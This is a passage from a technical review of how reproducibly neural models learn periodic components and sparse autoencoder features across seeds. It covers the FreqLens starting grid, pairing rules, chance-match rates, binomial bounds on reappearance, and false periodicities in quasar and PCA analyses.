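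According to the review, a training objective can select a period. In one family of models, the objective rewards the network for preserving distances between places within about $\sigma$ of each other. A wave much longer than $\sigma$ barely changes over that range, so it does little to separate nearby places. A very short wave makes them look too different. The loss is lowest at a frequency in between, which scales with $1/\sigma$, so the designer sets the period by choosing $\sigma$.

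In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict what an animal will sense next from its movement and incomplete sensations, without bump-shaped targets or coordinates. Units with periodic activity developed under all ten seeds, but their number varied widely, with a mean of 30.0 and a standard deviation of 19.2. The number of place-like units, which respond to particular locations, varied far less, with a mean of 299.4 and a standard deviation of 4.9.

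Wang and colleagues then removed the constraint that each unit must either always excite or always inhibit the others. The number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3, and the units that remained had irregular patterns instead of lattices. The drop in count alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because 58 was high for this design and 3 is only about 1.4 standard deviations below the ten-seed average. Removing the constraint under several seeds would show how much of the drop is due to its removal.

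### The starting grid of FreqLens

Chen and colleagues do not list the periods that correspond to FreqLens's 32 log-spaced starting frequencies, but simple arithmetic on their stated settings gives them, from 96 time steps down to 2:

$$p_k = 96 \times 48^{-k/31}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, 31$$

Each period is about 12 percent shorter than the one before. For hourly data, $k = 11$ gives 24.3 hours and $k = 17$ gives 11.5 hours. An untrained FreqLens therefore has a daily and a half-daily period by the paper's 15 percent criterion. According to the paper's description, the seed does not change these periods, so five untrained models would agree perfectly. Their shared daily period would also be closer to 24 hours than the daily period of any of the five trained models.

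The same calculation for every cycle that Chen and colleagues list on the two datasets gives the following, in hours:

| Dataset and cycle | Starting periods within 15 percent | Learned periods over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, half-daily | 11.5 and 13.0 | 11.7 to 11.9 |
| Traffic, daily | 21.5, 24.3 and 27.5 | 24.5 to 24.7 |
| Traffic, weekly | none (longest start 96) | 135.6 in one run |
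| Traffic, monthly | none (longest start 96) | 582.6 in one run |
| Weather, half-daily | 11.0 and 12.5 | 10.9 to 11.9 |
| Weather, daily | none (longest start 16) | 21.4 to 25.3 |
| Weather, weekly | none (longest start 16) | 160.0 in every run |

On Traffic, the two cycles with a starting period nearby returned in every run, while the two without one appeared once each, outside the 15 percent limit. We would expect this if the starting grid largely determined the result. The spread between runs is consistent with this, as it grew from zero before training to about 0.1 hours afterwards. The results are stable in Brzozowski and Chung's sense, but they do not show that training brings runs closer together.

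Training clearly moved some frequencies a long way. The Traffic periods of 135.6 and 582.6 hours must have come from frequencies that started at 96 hours or less, and on Weather the daily period must have started at 16 hours or less. The frequency that ended near 24.6 hours could have moved just as freely. Adam, the optimiser that Chen and colleagues used, can change a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a shift from 24.3 to 24.6 hours would take only about three steps. The wave may also have started at 21.5 or 27.5 hours, in which case it moved further. Something probably held it in place, and the daily cycle in the traffic data is a good candidate.

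The diversity penalty is another. Write $g_j$ for the gap between neighbouring frequencies on the log scale. The penalty on the $N = 32$ frequencies is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diversity}} = -\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\ln(g_j + \epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If the lowest and highest frequencies stay put, the penalty is smallest when all the gaps are equal, as they are in the starting grid. A wave that drifts towards one neighbour gets pushed back to the middle. The penalty has a weight of only 0.01 in the loss, so this push may be too weak to matter, but it works in the same direction under every seed.

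A proper rerun would give each seed new starting frequencies, drawn at random on the log scale between the same limits, along with new weights and a new batch order. It would save the frequencies throughout training. The final periods would need a stricter test than matching a calendar period, because about 93 percent of untrained models with random grids would contain a period within 15 percent of 24 hours. Only about 13 percent would contain one between 24.4 and 24.8 hours, and the probability that five untrained models would all have a period in that range is around 3 in 100,000.

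The two explanations predict different outcomes. In the single-cosine example from the first section, any starting period between 19.2 and 32 hours converged to 24 hours, and about 99 percent of random grids have at least one frequency in that range. If training moves the frequencies in FreqLens in the same way, the daily periods should converge in nearly every run. If the frequencies mostly stay where they start, the closest period in each run will typically be about an hour and a half above or below 24 hours. Convergence is not certain, because Kong and colleagues got scattered results from random starts on their artificial series.

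The rerun should also vary the design, and Chen and colleagues have already trained some of the models this requires. When they trained Traffic models without the diversity penalty, the forecast error barely changed (0.269 against 0.268). Traffic models without learnable frequencies did slightly better, at 0.264, so accurate forecasts don't show that the frequencies had to move. On Weather they tried 16, 64 and 128 waves in place of 32, each of which gives a different starting grid. The paper reports only forecast errors for these variants. If the trained models still exist, reading off their periods would take almost no work, and it would show whether the half-daily Weather period stays the same when the grid around it changes.

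## Matching components across runs and scoring agreement

To compare runs, a researcher has to decide which component of one run corresponds to which component of another. Components can't be matched by their position in the model, because their order is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that shuffling the features of a sparse autoencoder, with each atom kept together with its encoder weights, leaves its function unchanged, just as reordering neurons does. Yet comparing the original with the shuffled copy position by position would show almost no agreement.

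Matching components by position can also create agreement if they start from the same values in every run. FreqLens's twelfth wave starts at 24.3 hours under every seed, so comparing the twelfth waves of two runs would mostly show how far training had moved them. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar case, in which another group matched autoencoder features across neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 language models. The autoencoders were all initialised with the same random seed, and Paulo and Belrose think the good matches probably depended on this.

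### Distances between components

For two periods $p$ and $q$, a convenient distance is the difference between their logarithms:

$$d(p,q) = |\ln p - \ln q|$$

On this scale, 12 and 13 hours are as far apart as 24 and 26 hours. Frequencies give the same distance as periods, because inverting a number only changes the sign of its logarithm. A tolerance of 5 percent means the longer period may be at most 1.05 times the shorter one, so $d$ may be at most $\ln 1.05$, or about 0.049.

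Studies usually compare vector components, such as the atoms of an autoencoder, by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Many studies count a similarity of 0.7 or more as a match, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Some take the absolute value, so a vector also matches its exact reverse.

Cosine similarity can miss a period that did return. Every wave of frequency $f$ is a mixture of one cosine and one sine, and its phase sets the mixture:

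$$\cos(2\pi f t + \varphi) = \cos\varphi\,\cos(2\pi f t) - \sin\varphi\,\sin(2\pi f t)$$

If two runs learn the same 24-hour wave but one peaks six hours after the other, the waveforms have a cosine similarity of 0 over any whole number of days. The log distance between their periods is 0, correctly showing that the periods match. Researchers who also care about timing can compare the phases separately.

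### Three pairing rules and a small example

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each component of run A with the closest component of run B and counts a match if the two lie within the tolerance. Several components of A may share a partner.

One-to-one assignment matches each component in one run to a different component in the other, choosing the set of pairs with the smallest total distance or, for vectors, the largest total similarity. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ ways to match two runs with 32 components each, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

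Rank matching sorts both lists, for example by period, and pairs them in order.

Suppose run A learned periods of 8.0, 12.1 and 24.2 hours, and run B learned 11.9, 23.8 and 31 hours. The log distances are:

| Run A | 11.9 h in run B | 23.8 h in run B | 31 h in run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 h | 0.397 | 1.090 | 1.355 |
| 12.1 h | 0.017 | 0.676 | 0.941 |
| 24.2 h | 0.710 | 0.017 | 0.248 |

At a tolerance of 5 percent, nearest-neighbour matching pairs the period 12.1 with 11.9 and 24.2 with 23.8, because the periods in each pair differ by 1.7 percent. The period 8.0 has no match because its nearest neighbour, 11.9, is 49 percent longer. The score is therefore two out of three.

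Rank matching pairs 8.0 hours with 11.9, 12.1 with 23.8, and 24.2 with 31, and none of these pairs match. Run B has no period near 8 hours, so rank matching also mispairs every later period.

One-to-one assignment makes the same mistake if it simply minimises the total distance. The rank pairing has a total of 1.32, while the pairing that keeps both good matches has to put 8.0 with 31 and totals 1.39. The numbers in the example aren't special. For points on a line, pairing in sorted order always gives the smallest possible total distance, so plain one-to-one assignment of periods amounts to rank matching. The remedy is to apply the tolerance before the assignment:

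1. Compute the log distance between every component of run A and every component of run B.
2. Replace each distance above the tolerance with one large fixed penalty.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total.
4. Count the pairs within the tolerance and list what is left over in each run.

This gives two matches, with 8.0 hours left over in run A and 31 hours in run B.

High-dimensional vectors rarely have this problem. Unrelated directions all have a similarity close to 0, so it hardly matters how the leftovers pair up. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same fraction of shared features with the Hungarian algorithm as with nearest neighbours.

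### How the score depends on the tolerance

In the small example, the number of matches out of three changes with the tolerance as follows:

| Tolerance | Nearest neighbour, from run A | Nearest neighbour, from run B | One-to-one, tolerance first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 30% | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 50% | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Any tolerance from 1.7 to 28 percent gives two matches under all three methods. This stability is reassuring, and testing only one tolerance would not have revealed it. At 30 percent, the nearest-neighbour score depends on which run the count starts from, because 24.2 hours is matched to both 23.8 and 31 hours.

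In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) trained small dictionaries under three seeds in a setting where they knew the true features. At one fixed similarity threshold, 55 percent of the features counted as recovered under some seeds but not others. The average similarity between each true feature and its closest atom, which equals the area under the curve of the fraction recovered at each threshold, varied by at most 0.0054 across seeds. This average is much steadier, but it doesn't show which features recurred across seeds, because a loss for one feature can offset a gain for another.

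The choice between an average and a count may also explain part of a disagreement about sparse autoencoders. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, score two dictionaries by their average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$:

$$\text{score}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

They report an average similarity of about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ strongest features for each input, and argue that high consistency is achievable. Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their features. The studies used different models and sizes, but Paulo and Belrose also used a stricter test. They count a feature as shared only if its encoder weights and its decoder weights both match it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with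 a similarity of at least 0.7. An average of 0.80 could come from 70 percent of features at 0.97 and the other 30 percent at 0.40.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) sensibly reports three scores: the average best similarity, the share of features above 0.7, and the stricter count of shared features. Agreement between encoder and decoder on a feature's partner is not enough by itself, because *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the fraction of closely aligned features can be much smaller than the fraction with such agreement.

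The number of components also affects how to interpret a score. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained a 15-feature autoencoder under five seeds. Across the ten pairs of runs, an average of 14 of the 15 features (93.3 percent) matched at 0.7. A high score is therefore less impressive for a model with a handful of periods than for a dictionary of thousands, at least when chance matches are equally rare.

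### Matches that arise by chance

Chance matches between periods are not rare. For vectors, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance level by applying a random rotation to one of two dictionaries, which preserves the angles within that dictionary but destroys any correspondence with the other. After rotation, no pair reached a similarity of 0.7. This is unsurprising in 512 dimensions, where two random directions typically have an absolute similarity of about 0.04. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained on physics equations, uses a related reference, the matching score of two random dictionaries of the same size.

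A period is a single number, so periods from different runs can easily match by chance. Suppose each of two runs scatters 32 periods at random on the log scale between 2 and 96 hours, the range of FreqLens's starting grid. About 15 percent of the periods in one run would have a match in the other at a tolerance of 1 percent, about 56 percent at 5 percent, and about 90 percent at 15 percent. Chance matches are even more common when periods are evenly spaced, which FreqLens's diversity penalty favours. Two evenly spaced grids with a random offset between them would agree on 78 percent of their periods at a tolerance of 5 percent. An overall matching rate therefore means little without the rate for random periods.

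Chen and colleagues plot the learned frequencies from all five FreqLens runs together and describe the overlap as "near-perfect", but they do not match the runs with one another or score the overlap. They count a learned period as matching a familiar one if it is within 15 percent of it, so two runs can both match the daily cycle with periods that differ by as much as 35 percent.

Comparing the listed periods directly shows closer agreement between runs on Traffic than on Weather. On Traffic, all ten pairs of runs agree on the daily period within 1 percent and on the half-daily period within 2 percent. Random starting grids would rarely agree this closely on the daily period, but a shared grid could. On Weather, only four of the ten pairs agree on the daily period within 5 percent, and five agree on the half-daily period. The daily values fall into two groups, 21.4 to 22.2 hours and 24.8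 to 25.3 hours.

Two waves with matching periods can also serve different functions. Lim and colleagues checked for this problem in autoencoders by comparing when matched features were active. Over the same text, matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, while a feature's second-best match had a median correlation of at most 0.03. A similar check for a forecaster would involve feeding identical data to two runs and correlating the contributions of the matched waves.

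### The reappearance rate and the number of runs

A score for a pair of runs does not show which components are reliable. The reappearance rate does this for each component separately. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, choose one run as the anchor and count in how many of the $N$ other runs a component has a match. If component $i$ has $X_i$ matches, the estimate is

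$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{N}$$

With independent seeds, $X_i$ follows a binomial distribution, the same one that describes the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a biased coin. A few tosses cannot establish that a coin nearly always lands heads. If a component matches in all $N$ runs, the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on its true rate is the value at which a perfect record would occur just 5 percent of the time:

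$$p_{\text{low}}^{\,N} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/N}$$

| Matches, with no misses | Lower bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.47 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |
| 95 of 95 | 0.97 |

Five matches in five runs are compatible with a period that training finds only 55 percent of the time. Raising this lower bound to 95 percent requires 59 matches in 59 runs, or 92 in 93 if one run misses.

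For FreqLens, the bound of 0.55 applies if each of the five runs is compared with a target fixed in advance, such as 24 hours. If the target period comes from one of the runs, only the other four can test it, and the bound drops to 0.47. The ten pairs among the five runs can't be treated as ten independent trials, because each run appears in four of them.

The same arithmetic limits what can be concluded from a missing match. The 135.6-hour period that FreqLens learned on Traffic under seed 2024 has no listed counterpart in the other four runs, but its true reappearance rate could still be as high as 0.53. All these bounds apply only to new seeds in an otherwise identical set-up.

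Stable and unstable components are also harder to tell apart with few runs. With three runs, Lim and colleagues called a feature stable if it matched in both of the others. A feature with a true match rate of 0.7 would be called stable 49 percent of the time under that rule, but only 24 percent if it had to match in four other runs. They used such labels to test whether statistics from one run can predict which features will return in others. The best single predictor was how close a feature's nearest neighbours are to it in its own dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, this measure ranked the stable one higher 81 percent of the time with labels from three runs and 86 percent with labels from five. More reliable labels may explain the improvement.

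Some components remain unmatched even when more runs are added. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders with about 33,000 features each on Pythia-160m. On average, about 35 percent of the features in each autoencoder had no match in any of the other eight.

### Ninety-six autoencoders

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often features reappear, using far more runs than most studies use. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, so each feature could reappear in 95 others. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features and used 64 at a time. All 96 trained on activations from the same billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

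They matched features by nearest neighbour, with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. One-to-one matching selected nearly the same features, with an overlap of 0.978 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. They called a feature stable if its reappearance rate was at least 95 percent (91 or more matches in 95) and unstable if it was at most 5 percent (four or fewer).

The average rate was about 0.75, but few features were near it. Roughly half were stable, and a separate group of just under a tenth was unstable.

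Gerasimov and colleagues then masked features, setting their activity to zero, to see how much each group contributed. Stable features were active on 0.44 percent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 percent, so the researchers masked four unstable features for every stable one, which more than offset the difference. Masking unstable features barely reduced the share of variance the autoencoder could reconstruct, whereas masking a quarter as many stable ones reduced it substantially. The researchers found the same contrast in GPT-2's next-token predictions when they replaced the model's activations with the masked reconstructions.

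Unstable features also tended to respond to fragments of spelling, while stable ones tended to respond to constructions and meanings. In automatically generated descriptions of the features, the word "substring" appeared for 39 percent of unstable features and 11 percent of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4 percent of unstable features and 32 percent of stable ones.

The unstable features share structure across runs, so their directions are not arbitrary. As a group, they occupy a space with fewer effective dimensions than the stable features do, and the main directions of that space in one run describe the unstable features of other runs well. The unstable features seem to cover the same region in each run but divide it up differently.

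Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of about 0.25. The runs still agreed on the plane far better than chance. Periodic components can behave the same way, since the cosine and sine of one frequency span a plane and the phase may differ between runs. The example proves that a shared plane is enough to produce instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way.

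As the training data increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8 percent, while the stable share kept growing, but ever more slowly. The 8 percent figure is specific to this set-up. Across other models, layers and dictionary sizes, the unstable share ranged from 0.5 percent in a late layer of Gemma-2 2B to 47 percent in a large dictionary for Pythia-160m. Autoencoders that limited the number of active features in a different way had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed the activations less well.

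In the most useful control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders with the same settings on the activations of an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply over a wide range of similarity thresholds, so the procedure does not produce stable features from any input. Automatic descriptions of these features could still score highly, so a plausible description is weaker evidence than reappearance. But the control does not isolate meaning, because a trained model differs from a random one in many statistical ways.

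### Fourier peaks and ten time windows

*Beyond the Grid* (Janssen, Schaller and Rosenhahn, 2026) contains a rare test of periods themselves across seeds. Its method, Continuous Dictionary Pursuit, describes a series as a sum of simple curves called atoms, which include sine, square and sawtooth waves, as well as trends, bumps and steps. The method adds one atom at a time. It briefly fits ten candidates to the part of the series that the current sum leaves unexplained, keeps the best and refines its parameters. Occasionally, it also readjusts all the atoms together.

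Janssen and colleagues ran the method on 13 real series under ten seeds, with five atoms per series. They paired the periodic atoms by rank and calculated how much each frequency varied across seeds. For 76 percent of the matched atoms, the standard deviation was below 1 percent of the frequency, and for 81 percent it was below 5 percent. On 8 of the 13 series, every seed selected the same set of atom types. They conclude that the decompositions depend largely on the signal rather than the random start.

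The periodic candidates start at the strongest peaks of a Fourier transform of the part of the series not yet explained. In the first round, that is the whole series, so every seed gets the same peaks. In later rounds, the peaks differ between seeds only if earlier choices differed. The ten seeds therefore test whether the random parts of the search, such as the starting shapes of bumps and steps, lead the method to different frequencies. As with DEPTS, they do not test whether it would find the same frequencies from other starting frequencies. Janssen and colleagues deliberately avoid random starting frequencies because they can easily lead to poor local minima.

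The matching rule may have lowered the score. If one seed selects an extra sine wave, rank matching can mispair several others, as it did in the 8.0-hour example. Such mispairing may account for some of the 19 percent of atoms that varied by 5 percent or more. Matching within a tolerance and counting the unmatched atoms would show how many.

In a separate test, Janssen and colleagues fixed the seed and changed the data. They fitted each series on ten overlapping windows, each covering 80 percent of the training data. They grouped frequencies within 2 percent of one another and called a component persistent if it appeared in at least eight of the ten windows. Across the 13 series, they found 25 persistent components. The frequency varied by less than 1 percent for 24 of the 25, and the median variation was 0.02 percent.

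The grouping rule guarantees part of this result, because frequencies more than a few percent apart would not have counted as the same component. But a median of 0.02 percent is much tighter than the rule requires, and is good evidence that the fitted frequencies are precise. It is weaker evidence that the cycles last, because even the first and last windows share three quarters of their data. Comparing two windows with no shared data would be a harder test. No component was persistent on the Electricity and Weather series. Janssen and colleagues explain that many components in these series have similar strength, so different ones fill the five places in different windows.

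Wave type was less stable than frequency. Among persistent components, the method chose the most common type in only 76 percent of appearances, since a square wave and a sawtooth with the same period can fit the data about equally well. A researcher could reasonably report the period of such a component but should hesitate to report its shape.

Janssen and colleagues warn that atoms from real signals "should not be over-interpreted as true physical components". The method can only describe a series with the curves in its library. If the frequency of a real cycle drifts over time, no single atom fits it, and the method approximates it with several local ones. The parameters of those atoms describe the approximation rather than the real cycle, even if they are the same under every seed.

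## Comparing learned periods with known physical ones

Researchers need a reference from outside the model, such as the 24-hour day, to detect an error that all runs share, because comparing the runs with one another cannot reveal it. The seed and the model's design do not affect the length of a day, so an accurate match with it can count as evidence that a learned period came from the data.

A match with a familiar cycle mostly confirms what people already knew. Nobody needed a neural network to find out that roads are busier by day than by night. The match is useful as a check on the method: if it finds the cycles that people know about, they have some reason to trust it on a series whose cycles they don't know. How much reason depends on how often the match would have happened anyway:

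$$\text{strength of evidence} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{the model learned the cycle})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{the model did not})}$$

When the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the match is worthless as evidence.

A learned period would count as a discovery if nobody had listed it beforehand and other data later confirmed it. Chen and colleagues recommend learnable frequencies partly because they might reveal such a cycle, but the paper's comparison could not have found one. Five FreqLens runs on Traffic learned 160 periods in total, and the results table lists only the 12 that lie near a familiar cycle. Chen and colleagues plot the other 148 without interpreting them. Any unexpected cycle would be among these, mixed in with periods whose values are arbitrary.

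### How often a match happens by chance

Suppose a model has $N$ frequencies, evenly spaced on the log scale, and the highest is $R$ times the lowest. Neighbouring frequencies are then separated by a log distance of

$$g = \frac{\ln R}{N-1}$$

A target somewhere in this range is furthest from any frequency when it lies halfway between two of them, at a distance of $g/2$. Converted back into a relative difference, the largest possible error is

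$$\text{largest error} = \exp\left(\frac{\ln R}{2(N-1)}\right) - 1$$

FreqLens starts with $N = 32$ frequencies and $R = 48$, which puts every period between 2 and 96 time steps within 6.4 percent of an initial one. The paper's tolerance is 15 percent, so every period in that range has a match before training, including arbitrary ones such as 17 or 31 hours.

Training can spread the frequencies over the full permitted range, where the longest period is 480 times the shortest. The largest error then rises to 10.5 percent, which is still within the 15 percent tolerance. Even 24 evenly spaced frequencies would guarantee a match anywhere in that range. A match can fail only if the frequencies leave a wide gap, which evidently happened on Traffic, since no run learned a period within 15 percent of a week.

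With a stricter tolerance $\delta$, a match is no longer certain. If the grid's position is random relative to the target, the probability is

$$P(\text{match}) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{2(N-1)\ln(1+\delta)}{\ln R}\right)$$

| Tolerance | 32 frequencies over the starting range | 32 frequencies over the full range |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 10% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 25% |
| 5% | 78% | 49% |
| 10% | 100% | 96% |
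| 15% | 100% | 100% |

These rates are for one target period. A researcher who compares the learned periods with four familiar cycles at a tolerance of 1 percent would still find at least one match by chance about a third of the time, assuming the matches are independent and the frequencies cover the full range.

The average error is a quarter of the gap, or about 5 percent over the full range. On Weather, the learned daily periods differ from 24 hours by 6.2 percent on average, and the half-daily ones differ from 12 hours by 5.6 percent. An evenly spaced grid that was not fitted to the data would do about as well. The errors on Traffic are smaller, averaging 2.5 and 1.6 percent, but a single daily match that close would occur by chance 25 to 40 percent of the time. Having five runs does not strengthen the evidence, because all five started from the same grid.

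### The weekly cycle at 160.0 hours

On Weather, the weekly cycle that FreqLens learns is 160.0 hours under every seed. This is exactly the longest period it permits on that dataset, 960 steps of ten minutes. A week is 1,008 steps, so FreqLens could not have learned a period of 168 hours. The reported error of 4.8 percent is the distance from the limit to a week, $1 - 960/1008$, which could have been calculated before training.

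A reader who didn't know the limit might still have been suspicious of five identical values, because the other Weather periods varied noticeably between seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.6 hours for the daily one. The slower wave should be harder to estimate, because a 16-hour window contains only a tenth of its cycle. When the least certain period doesn't vary at all, the likely causes are a bound, a hard-coded value, or a parameter that never changed during training. The third doesn't apply here, since no wave started with a period above 16 hours.

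The formula that converts $\theta$ into a frequency shows how strongly training pushed the frequency toward its lower limit, because the frequency approaches that limit as $\theta$ falls but never reaches it. The slowest wave starts at $\theta \approx -4$. Its period rounds to 160.0 hours only when $\theta$ is below about $-14$, so in all five runs training kept lowering $\theta$ long after the period had stopped changing visibly.

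A weekly cycle could do this, because its period is just beyond the limit, but a monthly cycle, a seasonal drift, or the model's own diversity penalty could too. The penalty falls as the gaps between neighbouring frequencies widen. Most waves have a neighbour on each side, but the slowest has only one, so slowing it further always widens that gap. The penalty has a small weight, but the Adam optimiser rescales each parameter's updates, so even a weak gradient can move a frequency a long way if nothing opposes it. The result might have been 160.0 hours even on data with no weekly cycle.

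An easy check is to read the longest period from each of the five Traffic models, which would show whether waves drift to the 960-step limit there too. For Traffic, that limit is 960 hours, which is a third longer than a month and matches none of the listed cycles. The table of matches would therefore have left out the slowest Traffic wave if it ended at the limit.

### Precision and accuracy

Precision is how closely repeated measurements agree, and accuracy is how close they come to the truth. For a set of estimates, the average squared error splits into two parts:

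$$\text{average squared error} = (\text{average} - \text{truth})^2 + \text{variance}$$

FreqLens learned a daily period of $24.6 \pm 0.1$ hours on Traffic, where the 0.1 measures only how much the result varies across seeds. The squared error relative to 24 hours is $0.6^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.37$, and 97 percent of it comes from the systematic error that all runs share. Training with a thousand more seeds would estimate the mean more precisely but would not bring it closer to 24. Reading the 0.1 as an ordinary error bar on the true period would wrongly imply that the traffic cycle is not a day long.

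Over the 96-hour window, a 24.6-hour wave falls only about 2.4 hours behind a 24-hour wave. By the single-cosine formula given earlier, it still explains about 97 percent of the 24-hour wave's variation once its amplitude and phase are fitted to the window. The loss is therefore nearly flat between the two periods, and a weak influence such as the starting grid or the diversity penalty could determine where a learned frequency stops.

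The plain Fourier transform came closer, at 24.1 hours. A 96-hour window has no such period on its list, so Chen and colleagues must have used a longer stretch of data or some form of interpolation. A longer stretch is the obvious cure for this kind of error. By the $1/L$ rule, separating 24 from 24.6 hours without further assumptions takes a window of

$$\frac{1}{1/24 - 1/24.6} = 984 \text{ hours}$$

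or 41 days. The comparison is a little unfair to FreqLens if the transform had that much data at once, but it's the better guide to the actual length of the cycle.

How accurately a learned period must be measured depends on how close the candidate physical periods are to each other. The main lunar tide has a period of 12.42 hours, which is 3.5 percent longer than half a solar day. Telling which of the two a model of harbour water levels had learned would require a tolerance well below 3.5 percent and about 15 days of continuous data. With a tolerance of 15 percent, a learned period close to either one would match both.

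### Cycles from smooth random data

Some series have no cycle and yet give a definite period under every seed. Take a simple random process in which each value is a fraction $\beta$ of the previous value plus fresh noise:

$$x_t = \beta x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

With $\beta$ close to 1, the series wanders slowly up and down. A short stretch may contain two or three roughly evenly spaced humps, which a sine wave will fit well. Every run trains on the same humps, so every run can learn the same period. That period does come from the data, but it arose by chance in one stretch and won't continue in the next.

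Astronomers have long argued about this. Quasars are extremely bright galactic centres powered by matter falling into a black hole, and their light varies irregularly. A regular cycle could mean that two black holes are orbiting each other. A search of 243,486 quasars picked out PG 1302-102, with a reported period of 5.2 years in about ten years of data. Vaughan, Uttley and colleagues (2016), in *False periodicities in quasar time-domain surveys*, compared a sine wave with a damped random walk, the continuous-time version of the process above. The data favoured the random walk by a factor of more than $10^{60}$, partly because the two maxima had different heights, which a sine wave cannot reproduce.

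They then simulated 100,000 light curves from each of two random processes, with the same observing dates as the real quasar. Between one and two in every thousand looked convincingly periodic. Most of these false periods lay between 4.0 and 5.3 years, and the strongest were close to 5.3, near the longest period the search allowed. Genuine sine waves were easiest to recover at periods of around two years. False periods tend to be long because most of the variation in these processes is slow, and one slow wave often dominates a short record by chance. This is another reason to doubt a period close to the longest one allowed, such as FreqLens's 160.0 hours.

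Counting how often a cycle repeats in the data helps avoid mistaking random variation for a real cycle. In a preliminary test by Vaughan and colleagues, even perfect sine waves were hard to tell from random variation with fewer than two cycles of data, but fairly easy with about five. A few months of traffic data contain about a hundred daily cycles, which is plenty, but too few monthly cycles.

The choice of null control matters just as much. White noise, in which each value is independent of the others, is the easiest null to generate but the least informative, because beating it shows only that the series has some structure in time, which is already known for data from a quasar or a road. Vaughan and colleagues found that adding too much white noise to their simulations reduced the number of false periods by more than a factor of ten, so a poorly chosen null can make an ordinary result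 look rare.

Vaughan and colleagues also criticised some of the published searches for quoting significance against white noise. A later review, *Observational Signatures of Supermassive Black Hole Binaries* (2023), calls it a misconception that the searches ignored random variability, because all the systematic ones assumed a damped random walk. The review still expects many of the roughly 250 candidates to be false. The two positions are compatible because a null model can include random variability and still have the wrong spectrum. When Vaughan and colleagues steepened the damped random walk's spectrum at high frequencies, the rate of false periods rose to about one in 200.

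### Waves from principal component analysis

The analysis can also turn smooth data into waves. Principal component analysis (PCA), which researchers often apply to a network's activations, finds the pattern that accounts for the most variation in a dataset, then the pattern at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) shows that smooth signals and signals shifted in time produce oscillating components even when nothing in them oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss this result in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*.

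The mathematics is short. Suppose the covariance between the values at times $s$ and $t$ depends only on how far apart they are, so that it equals $c(s-t)$. The principal components are the patterns that the covariance matrix leaves unchanged except for their size. Applied to a wave of frequency $f$, the matrix gives

$$\sum_t c(s-t)\, e^{2\pi i f t} = e^{2\pi i f s} \sum_u c(u)\, e^{-2\pi i f u}$$

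The right side is the same wave multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on $s$, so waves are the principal components of any such data. This is exact if the window closes into a loop and approximate if it is only long. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the corresponding result for physical systems on a regular lattice, where the sizes of the components are related to the discrete Fourier transform of the samples.

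A random walk, which adds an independent random step each time, can produce a component with a period of one day even though it has no daily cycle. If each window has its own average subtracted, component $k$ is close to a cosine that completes $k$ half-cycles in the window, so its period is $2L/k$, where $L$ is the window length. For 96 hourly values, the first eight periods are 192, 96, 64, 48, 38.4, 32, 27.4 and 24 hours. The eighth component accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation, against 61 percent for the first, so a researcher who checked its size would probably not mistake it for a real daily cycle.

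Training can look like a random walk. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proved that a long random walk in many dimensions, projected onto its principal components, traces Lissajous curves, the looping figures that two sine waves draw when plotted against each other. The paper compared this with the path of the weights during training in a linear model and in ResNet-50, a large image classifier. The variation was distributed over the components much as it is in a random walk with drift. Loops in a plot of a training path are therefore weak evidence that the weights moved in cycles.

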